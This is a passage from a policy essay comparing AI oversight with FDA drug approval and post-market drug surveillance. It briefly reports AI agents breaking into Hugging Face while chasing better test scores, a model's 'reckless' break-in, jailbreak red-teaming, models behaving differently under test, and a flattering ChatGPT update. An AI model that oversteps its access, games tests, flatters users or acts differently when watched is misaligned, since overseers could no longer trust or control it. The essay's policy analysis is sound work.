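American law has a similar gap. California requires developers to report certain incidents and has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but both measures apply only after an incident. The Select Agent Program can stop work with a listed virus before it starts, but no American official has a general power to do the same for a private company's dangerous AI test. OpenAI now says governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. This would help close the gap if the requirement covered research as well as products.

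### How much this changes the comparison

The new disclosures weaken the evidence that almost all harm occurs after release. In the AI Incident Database, incidents after deployment outnumber those before it by about 44 to one. If each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified counted as a separate incident before deployment, the ratio would fall to about eight to one, so one company's review of its own records could change the result more than fivefold.

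This recount is unfair because many of the notifications may not involve harm, and a single post-release entry can cover thousands of victims. The millions of sexualised images that Grok posted could count as one incident. More harm almost certainly still occurs after release, but the ratio of 44 to one is not a reliable measure of how much more.

The harm before release has also been mild so far. The incidents described here exposed data, compromised accounts and destroyed some records, but they are not known to have killed or injured anyone. Criminals and spies have probably done more damage with released models, and people in crisis also depend on how those models respond.

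The argument from severity is that the same failures could do more harm next time. Unreleased models are often more capable than public ones, and developers sometimes run them without the usual safeguards and in very large numbers. If hundreds of agents attacked a hospital network instead of a platform for AI models, people could die even if the agents were again only trying to get a better test score.

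Such a disaster could outweigh many ordinary harms even if it were unlikely. No one can calculate its probability from a few mild incidents, just as no one could settle the dispute over bird flu from the few infections in American laboratories.

Anthropic's records show that rare failures add up inside a company too. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 intrusions. The true rate could be higher, since the search missed some records and many of the runs may never have had internet access. The current rate could be much lower, since Anthropic now isolates its tests better.

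These failures are also unusually practical to prevent, because only a few companies develop the largest models and inspectors could visit them. Governments have good reason to regulate AI laboratories early, even if only a small share of AI harm begins there.

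## Drug approval as a model for releasing AI

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and again before it sells the drug. The FDA approves a drug for sale only after judging the evidence for it.

Congress created this requirement after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. A company had sold a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, describes how the law changed. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the FDA had only 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that drugs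 worked.

### One drug, from first volunteer to label

A company with a new drug to prevent migraine first tests it on cells and animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an ethics committee approves the plan, the trial can start.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy. Researchers start with a small dose and raise it to learn how the body absorbs the drug, how much people can tolerate, and what the most common side effects are. They can't learn whether the drug prevents migraine, because most volunteers don't get migraines.

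Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Researchers compare doses and look for the first signs of benefit and for side effects that healthy volunteers didn't have or that take weeks to appear.

Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo because people often join a trial when their migraines are unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway. Suppose patients start with eight migraine days a month, and the average falls to six on the placebo and four on the drug. The drug prevents two days a month, not four. With ten patients in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but with several hundred it almost certainly isn't.

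Larger trials also reveal rarer side effects. The arithmetic behind the rule of three gives the chance that at least one person in a group taking the drug will have a particular side effect:

| How often it occurs | 50 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

A trial can record cases of a side effect without revealing that the drug caused them. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 22 or 23 heart attacks on the drug and 15 on the placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in five, so they might well dismiss it. If two million people then took the drug for the same length of time, it would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks.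 Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval.

The company then applies to sell the drug. FDA reviewers analyse the trial data themselves and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Severe nausea might be acceptable in a drug that treats cancer but not in one that prevents two migraine days a month. A standard review takes about ten months. About a tenth of the drugs that enter human trials are approved.

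An approved drug has a label that states what the drug is for, who should take it, the dose and the known dangers. The company may promote the drug only for the approved use. Doctors can legally prescribe it for other conditions, so even the FDA doesn't fully control how a product is used after release.

### Claude Mythos and its widening circles

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a good AI counterpart to the phases of a drug trial. The company widened access in steps:

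| Date | Who gained access | Permitted use | Evidence or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | Internal work | A 24-hour review |
| April | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | Finding and fixing software flaws | A published report on the model's abilities and safety |
| June 2 | About 200 organisations | Mainly the same | Each new one had to meet security requirements |
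| June 9 | The public | General use | New safeguards, which outsiders had tested |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme that gave the April group access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. The safety report was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The June 2 expansion added partners from more than 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026).

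A week later, Anthropic launched two products built on one newer model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to look for dangerous requests. If a request concerns hacking, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity limits, and only the Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity limits but without the biology ones.

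This is similar to approving one drug for different uses in different patients. It is stricter than a drug label in one respect, because Anthropic can block a forbidden use, whereas the FDA can't stop a doctor from prescribing a migraine drug for another condition.

The evidence was serious but limited. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Such a jailbreak would defeat the safeguards on almost any request. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Under the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours. At that rate, a thousand people trying for an hour each would find about three. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

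The steps also differ from drug trials in ways that weaken the evidence. A drug trial starts small to protect the participants, but Anthropic started small mainly to protect everyone else. Patients in a phase 3 trial have the same disease as the patients who will later take the drug, whereas Anthropic chose partners it could trust. The partners' experience showed how well the model finds flaws but very little about what criminals would do with it, and adding another 150 trustworthy organisations doesn't fix this.

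The product also changed between steps. The partners had used Mythos Preview, but the public received a newer model with new safeguards. A drug company that ran its trials on one compound and then sold a related one would have to start the trials again.

Anthropic decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after considering no existing safeguards sufficient. The safeguards may have improved that quickly. A regulator could have made this easier to judge by agreeing with Anthropic in April on what the safeguards had to achieve.

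But the quality of a regulator's tests limits the quality of its decisions. In June, Anthropic's automated assessment found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. An official who read those results would have had little reason to refuse approval over misaligned behaviour, yet in September Anthropic called a break-in by the model reckless.

Staging did give the people who maintain important software about two months to fix flaws before anyone else could use a similar model to find them, a benefit that drug trials lack.

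### What exactly would a regulator approve?

A migraine tablet sold ten years from now must contain the same active ingredient, in the same amount, as the tablets in the trial. A chatbot can change after release, because the developer can alter its weights, classifiers or standing instructions, and customers can connect it to new tools.

Requiring approval for every change would have delayed OpenAI's April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but it would also have delayed the fix. If changes needed no approval, the version the regulator had approved would soon be out of use. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. This works well for software that looks for tumours in scans, because the manufacturer can repeat the same test after each update.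 The approach would be much harder to apply to a model that also writes contracts and operates a web browser.

The benefit of a general-purpose model is just as hard to define. Researchers testing a migraine drug can count the days patients have migraines, but "general use" has no equivalent measure, so a regulator would have nothing definite to weigh against the risks.

Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argued for requiring approval before release. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (general-purpose models that other products are built on) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as these devices and that their risks might be just as severe. It recommended one approval gate for the model, the most obvious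 point at which risks can spread, and a second for products in high-risk areas. Developers would have to prove safety, and independent auditors would check their evidence.

The institute also acknowledged that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings, so its methods might miss unexpected abilities and effects on society as a whole.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, gives that problem more weight. The report found that the FDA's approach transfers best to applications, where testers can check whether a product is safe and works. It said identifying every possible harm from a base model in advance might be impossible, and suggested that the way governments regulate risk across the financial system could be more useful for these models. It took no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

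AI Now also argues that approval produces knowledge. Drug companies study how their products work partly because they can't sell them otherwise, and the FDA publishes much of what it learns. AI developers do a lot of safety research, but no regulator decides which questions they must answer before a release.

AI Now is right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for everything. But a regulator can refuse a model that fails a test for one catastrophic harm without having a complete list of harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's first gate therefore makes sense for the few abilities that are dangerous in almost any product, such as helping a beginner make a pandemic virus. Hazards that depend on what a product is permitted to do should be tested for in the finished product.

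*Certified Safe* borrows mainly from the way the United States certifies aircraft. Its process would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorization. It describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that it has agreed security measures in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to test each one.
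3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the developer may release the model and what it must keep doing to make it safe.

This suits AI better than drug approval does in one way, because it covers dangers that arise during training, such as the theft of weights. *Certified Safe* acknowledges difficulties, including developers secretly using a model without approval and the lack of reliable experiments. The lack of reliable experiments is the bigger problem, because an AI model, unlike an aircraft wing that an engineer bends until it breaks, may behave differently when it is being tested.

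*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation by citing only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators had certified after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a similar problem in AI, where most of the expertise is also inside the companies.

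None of the three designs became law. By July 2024, AI Now thought any compulsory check before release was a distant prospect in the United States. Policy moved instead towards asking developers to write and publish their own safety rules, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### From a voluntary review to three bills

Mythos changed the debate. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months before April 2026 dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, suggested requiring proof that new models are safe before release, "just like an FDA drug".

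The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than that. It asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the order explicitly does not create compulsory licensing, which would need a new law or an existing legal power that the order doesn't mention.

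Ten days later, the government went much further and barred foreigners from using Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) described the ban as a "chaotic" preview of how the administration might regulate AI. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the ban apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and that it rested on no formal tests or agreed limits. The government relied on export controls, which Harvard Law Review explains are a poor fit, partly because the administration had cancelled the rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

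Next, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both conclude that the review is voluntary in name only.

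The administration finished a detailed framework for the review in August but didn't publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The public therefore can't know what evidence the government considers sufficient, whereas the FDA publishes guidance on what a drug trial should measure.

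Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in a separate accord to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The accord isn't binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Congress has three more ambitious proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in other ways:

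| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Rule for release | Approval required for each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards |
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

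The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. Both focus on release, so the Act's approval rule would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that required audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

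The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The Act also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

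### Delay, competition and political abuse

A drug-style review could take longer than a model's useful life. If the FDA's ten-month timetable had applied to Mythos Preview from April 2026, the review would have ended in February 2027, eight months after Anthropic replaced the model. Regulators also have an incentive to be slow, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but rarely notices the people a delayed one would have helped.

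AI reviews don't need to take that long. Drug trials are slow mainly because illnesses and side effects take time to develop, whereas a tester can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Thirty days is enough to look for dangerous hacking or biology skills, but not for effects that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

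Stratfor warns that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A review before release mainly delays sales, since the developer can keep improving the model and using it internally. The economic cost is therefore smaller than it looks, although lost revenue could still reduce the company's research spending. The safety benefit is also smaller, because the model stays in use inside the company during the review.

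Approval can also protect large companies from small ones, a criticism that the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now both make of the FDA. The burden for frontier developers would probably be modest, since even METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack used only a tiny fraction of what it costs to build a leading model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a small company that adapts someone else's model, so lawmakers would need to exempt it or simplify its review. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, says the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act could expose trade secrets. This problem looks manageable, because the FDA already handles secret formulas and manufacturing methods, and the law forbids it to reveal them.

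Political abuse is harder to rule out. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It would prefer that developers voluntarily show new models to the government a few weeks before release. The ban on Fable 5 gives this fear some support, because Transformer couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company the administration disliked.

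But the ban happened without a licensing law, and the official review was voluntary. Avoiding a formal system didn't stop officials from using their power, and it left them with fewer rules to follow. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

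A law could limit abuse by setting clear standards and short deadlines, and by making the government justify each refusal in court. Courts may require these protections if they decide that a model's outputs count as free speech. The regulator's independence also matters. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The president also chooses the head of the FDA, so no law would keep politics out entirely. Still, the FDA gives companies written reasons for rejecting a drug, and they can challenge those reasons, whereas in June Anthropic had no published standard it could show it had met.

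## Monitoring after release, in medicine and in AI

Of the 222 novel medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a public safety notice or a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), as Swank reports in *FDA's Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance System*. Trials before approval can't reveal every harm, so regulators keep monitoring a drug once ordinary patients take it. Systematically collecting evidence about a product's harms after it goes on sale is called post-market surveillance, or pharmacovigilance in medicine.

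### From a report to a warning

Suppose a 60-year-old man takes an antibiotic for a skin infection and his kidneys fail four days later. If the drug is to blame, the FDA can find out in these steps:

1. The man's doctor reports the case to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA. American doctors and patients do this voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on what they hear. They have 15 days if the reaction is serious and the label doesn't mention it.
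2. Staff code the report. They translate a phrase such as "his kidneys shut down" into a standard term from an international medical dictionary, so that software can find similar cases.
3. Reviewers look for a signal, meaning information that suggests the drug may cause a harm nobody had linked to it. They read new reports every week and also search the whole database with statistics.
4. They gather all the similar cases and judge whether the drug is a plausible cause. The case against it is stronger if the harm began soon after the first dose and ended when the patient stopped taking it.
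5. Epidemiologists test the signal in a study that compares people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.
6. The FDA acts. It can require a warning, write to doctors, restrict who may get the drug or ask the manufacturer to withdraw it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how detailed the report is. Swank contrasts two versions of the kidney case. One states only that a man taking the drug developed kidney failure. The other is far better evidence because it shows that his kidneys were normal on the day he started the drug, failed four days later and recovered within five days of stopping. About 95% of reports reach the FDA through manufacturers, which have the most to lose from them.

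The FDA doesn't always withdraw a drug confirmed to cause harm. Galson (2005), who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress that the agency also considers how serious the patient's disease is, what other treatments exist and what would happen to people who went without the drug.

The system works well for harms that are rare, sudden and strange. Ticagrelor prevents blood clots in people with heart disease. After doctors published the case of a patient taking ticagrelor whose heart's electrical signals stopped reaching its lower chambers, FDA reviewers found 26 similar cases in their database. In 15 patients the problem began within a day of the first dose, so it was easy to suspect the drug, and its label now carries a warning.

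Reports can also reveal misuse that no trial would include. The FDA received reports of dangerous heart rhythms in people taking loperamide, an ordinary diarrhoea medicine, and most of them had deliberately taken very large amounts.

### The proportional reporting ratio

By the end of 2019 the FDA's database held more than 19 million reports, including over 2 million from that year. Reviewers need a quick way to find unusual combinations of drug and harm in a collection that large. One of the simplest methods is the proportional reporting ratio, which Britain's medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

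Imagine a database of about a million reports, of which 1,000 concern a new migraine drug:

| | Liver failure | Any other problem | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 5,000 | d = 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio compares liver failure's share of the reports about the migraine drug with its share of the reports about everything else:

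[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (30/1,000) / (5,000/1,000,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

Analysts often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if it is based on three or more cases and passes a statistical test for chance. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a similar rule. The migraine drug easily meets these criteria, since it would have only about five reports of liver failure if it were typical.

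All four numbers count reports, and the database contains nothing about people who took a drug and stayed well, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out. The 30 cases might have come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and doctors might have reported half of all cases or one in fifty. A ratio of 6 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely.

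The ratio can change even when the danger stays the same. If a news story prompts 1,000 extra reports of nausea from people taking the migraine drug, the share of reports that involve liver failure falls to 30 in 2,000 and the ratio falls to 3. If a law firm instead advertises for patients with liver failure, and 270 old cases are reported as a result, the share rises to 300 in 1,270 and the ratio rises to 47.

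Researchers have compared disproportionality measures from spontaneous reports with risks estimated in proper studies and found moderate to weak correlations, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. These measures are useful for deciding which harms to investigate, but not for estimating how likely a patient is to experience any of them.

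### The heart attacks that voluntary reports missed

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999. Its advantage over older painkillers was a lower risk of stomach ulcers. In November 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug, Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without an apparent increase in heart attacks or strokes.

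The first warning came from another trial, not from doctors' reports. In 2000 Merck gave the FDA the results of a study of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Some took a high dose of Vioxx and the rest took naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and at first the accepted explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

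A placebo group could have settled the question, but patients with severe arthritis could not go without pain relief. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in April 2002. The decisive comparison came in September 2004 from a trial in people at risk of colon polyps, who could safely take a placebo. After 18 months, people taking Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo. Merck stopped selling the drug that same month, after more than 80 million people had used it.

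Voluntary reports contributed almost nothing to detecting the heart attack risk of Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's global collection of reports. The first report linking Vioxx to an acute heart attack arrived in late 2003, and the statistical signal appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was coming off the market or had already gone. Reports then surged. In 93% of the 2,422 cases, the heart attack had happened before the withdrawal but nobody reported it until afterwards. Patadia and colleagues think publicity caused the surge, and suggest that lawyers may have encouraged it.

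Doctors had good reason not to report, but coding may have exaggerated the delay. The search terms included "acute myocardial infarction" but apparently not "myocardial infarction", which is a separate term in the dictionary, so the search may have missed some earlier reports of heart attacks.

Suppose a million people in their seventies take a painkiller for a year. Ten thousand of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug causes another 2,000. It also causes 20 cases of a severe skin reaction that would otherwise affect one person in the million. Doctors who see the skin reaction will suspect a medicine at once, but when a 74-year-old smoker has a heart attack, they will suspect the smoking. The skin reaction is therefore likely to produce the first signal, even though the drug causes 100 times as many heart attacks. Even if doctors reported every heart attack after every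 drug, the 20% increase would raise the reporting ratio to only about 1.2, well below the usual threshold of 2.

### What patient records could have shown

Ordinary medical records list a patient's illnesses whether or not the doctor suspects a drug caused them. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, used the records of British family doctors to find 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They matched these patients with 10,745 users of similar age who had not. If Vioxx were harmless, the two groups should have been about equally likely to be taking it when the event happened. Instead, 42% of the first group were current users, compared with 37% of the second. After adjustment for smoking, diabetes and other differences, current users had an 18% higher risk than people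 who had stopped. This method would have produced a clear signal three years after Vioxx went on the market.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues also compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods in the same patient's life, which removes lifelong differences between people, such as their genes. This method showed an 83% higher risk and produced a signal after only two years, but the result is less reliable because more people were starting Vioxx every month. Patients were therefore more likely to be taking it in their most recent three months than in an earlier period, even if it had no effect on their hearts.

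Patadia and colleagues found an even earlier signal, in 2000, in records from four European countries. However, their method didn't correct for differences between users and non-users, and such records can take up to a year to become available. A cautious estimate is that good monitoring could have raised the alarm around 2002, two years before the withdrawal.

There was also cruder evidence from hospital admissions. According to *The Tell-Tale Heart*, heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5% while Vioxx and a similar drug were both on sale, and fell back within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the drugs probably don't explain the whole rise. If a tenth of local people at risk took them, those people's risk would have had to almost triple to produce an increase that large.

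Nobody knows how many heart attacks and strokes Vioxx caused. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told Congress that it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional ones in the United States. Kweder disputed that estimate at the same hearing (PBS broadcast the exchange). Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million worldwide, calculated by applying the final trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That is almost certainly too high, because many people took the drug for much less time than the patients in the trial.

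### Common harms among chatbot users

Suicide among chatbot users is hard to interpret for the same reason as heart attacks among elderly patients. Many cases would have happened anyway.

If a chatbot has 100 million users in a population where 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 10,000 users a year will die this way even if the chatbot has no effect. If it raises the risk by 5%, the total will be 10,500, and if it lowers the risk by 5%, perhaps by persuading some people to call a helpline, the total will be 9,500. In all three scenarios, journalists could find thousands of people who had used the chatbot before they died, and some of the conversations would be disturbing. A collection of such cases can't show whether the chatbot causes 500 deaths a year or prevents 500. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis have the same limitation.

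Chat logs are still better evidence than most drug reports because they record exactly what the model wrote and when. If a chatbot recommended a lethal dose of a medicine, the log proves it. An agent that deletes a customer's database leaves a similar record. These failures resemble the ticagrelor cases, and a good reporting system should catch them quickly.

A developer can replay the same conversation a thousand times and count how often the model repeats its mistake. Doctors usually can't run a similar test, because giving a patient a suspect drug again may be dangerous. But replaying a conversation tests only the model's responses and doesn't show what the person would have done after a different answer.

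To learn that, someone has to compare people. A developer could release a new version to a random half of its users and compare how the two halves fare. Developers already run trials like this, but OpenAI's trial of its flattering April 2025 update measured ratings and habits of use, not how users fared. A sudden change can also serve as a rough experiment. Researchers could check whether psychiatric emergencies rose and fell with the April update, as heart attacks did in Boston, but the update was probably in use too briefly for them to detect anything but a very large effect.

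Comparisons of heavy and light chatbot users are easy to make but can easily mislead, because illness can itself lead people to use a chatbot more. Drug researchers know this problem well, since patients often take a painkiller for the first symptoms of a disease that doctors haven't yet diagnosed. It also affects studies of emotional dependence, because lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. A study that asked randomly chosen volunteers to stop using chatbots for a month would be more convincing, though it would miss people who can't bear to stop.

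Bad advice requires a different comparison, with whatever people would have relied on instead. A chatbot that answers 5% of medical questions wrongly does good if it replaces a search engine that misleads people 10% of the time, but does harm if it replaces a doctor who is wrong 1% of the time. Its error rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it is doing good or harm.

### Three kinds of data, held by different people

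The Vioxx studies were possible because the same records showed who took the drug and who fell ill. No company or agency has records showing both who used an AI system and who was harmed.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the evidence into three kinds:

| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually has it | What gets in the way |
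|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Amount of use by industry or region, time offline | The host, the company whose computers run the model | Rivals could learn where the market is growing |
| Application use | What people use the product for, which tools it uses, chat logs | The maker of the app | Users' privacy and secrets about the product's design |
| Incidents and impacts | Injuries, discrimination, refused requests, closed accounts | Victims, public bodies and companies each have a part | Cost, unclear definitions and the risk of informing attackers |

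OpenAI fills several of these roles for ChatGPT, but other products split them among more companies. For example, Microsoft hosts a model from the French company Mistral, and other firms build applications on it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may not share usage data with anyone.

Suppose several hundred employers screen job applications with products that share one model, and the model marks down applicants with certain names. The company hosting the model can see heavy traffic from recruitment software but not who got a job. Each software company sees only its own clients' applicants, and each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone links the three sets of data, which is why Stein and colleagues want monitoring to be "interconnected". They argue that governments should organise it, because companies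 have little incentive to share and outside researchers have little access.

Privacy is the most serious obstacle to monitoring AI after release. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and app makers often promise their customers confidentiality. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate conversations, but people who know they are sharing will behave differently or decline. Britain's statistics office has found one compromise with payment companies, which send it totals rather than individual purchases. A 2017 law also lets the office compel businesses to hand over certain data.

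Totals of AI use would show how quickly hospitals or law firms are adopting it, but totals would not have exposed the harm from Vioxx, because researchers needed individual records to see that the people taking the drug were also the people having heart attacks. So although totals protect privacy best, they are the least useful for finding out whether a chatbot causes a common harm. Health researchers analyse individual records inside secure systems and publish only the results, and chatbot companies could do the same with the records of users who agree.

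Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because a regulator can keep a company's sales by region confidential, as the FDA does with manufacturing methods. But Stein and colleagues warn that complete secrecy can let commercial interests prevail over public safety, so a sensible rule would publish the harms but not the sales figures.

Little post-release monitoring of AI exists yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed monitoring as of April 2026 and found that researchers often have to piece together usage from surveys, public registers and companies' voluntary statements. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some anonymised statistics. Application makers keep logs and collect complaints inconsistently, and few follow a common standard. The paper lists as unsolved how to link these kinds of data and how to give companies a reason to collect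 them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The developers averaged 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use, their lowest score in any area.

### Why incident counts follow the news

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database partly fill the gap with press reports and voluntary submissions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search news stories for AI incidents.

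For an event to appear in either database, the victim has to notice the harm and realise that AI was involved, someone has to tell a journalist, an editor has to find the story interesting, and the story has to be added to the database. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity meets all these conditions within hours, but harm from a bank's biased lending model may go unnoticed because rejected customers never learn why they were turned down.

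Suppose AI systems give 1,000 people harmful medical advice every month and newspapers report 1% of the cases. A database of these reports would gain ten entries a month. Then a famous actor falls ill after following a chatbot's advice, reporters start looking for similar stories, and coverage rises to 5%. The database would now gain 50 entries a month, a fivefold increase, although the number of victims hasn't changed. Vioxx reports rose in the same way after the drug's withdrawal. Coverage can also fall as a type of failure becomes familiar, so the count could shrink while harm grows.

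Ziosi and colleagues make the same criticism, that these databases may record the events that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst. The FDA warns about its own, much larger collection: "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports."

Like voluntary drug reports, the AI databases are still useful because a single credible entry can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. They are much less reliable for comparing companies, because a popular chatbot has more users, more failures and more reporters watching it.

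### How the FDA watches AI in medical devices

Medical devices that use AI are the closest thing to a working example of monitoring AI after release. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 such devices, many of them for reading scans. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. In 2026 the FDA began merging its separate reporting systems into one, and planned to add device reports in May.

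Software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might miss one bleed in fifty, then start missing one in ten when the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are slightly different. Some patients would get worse. Their doctors know that strokes often get worse, so they would have no particular reason to blame the software, and nobody would file a report. As with Vioxx, the harm would be a modest increase in a common event.

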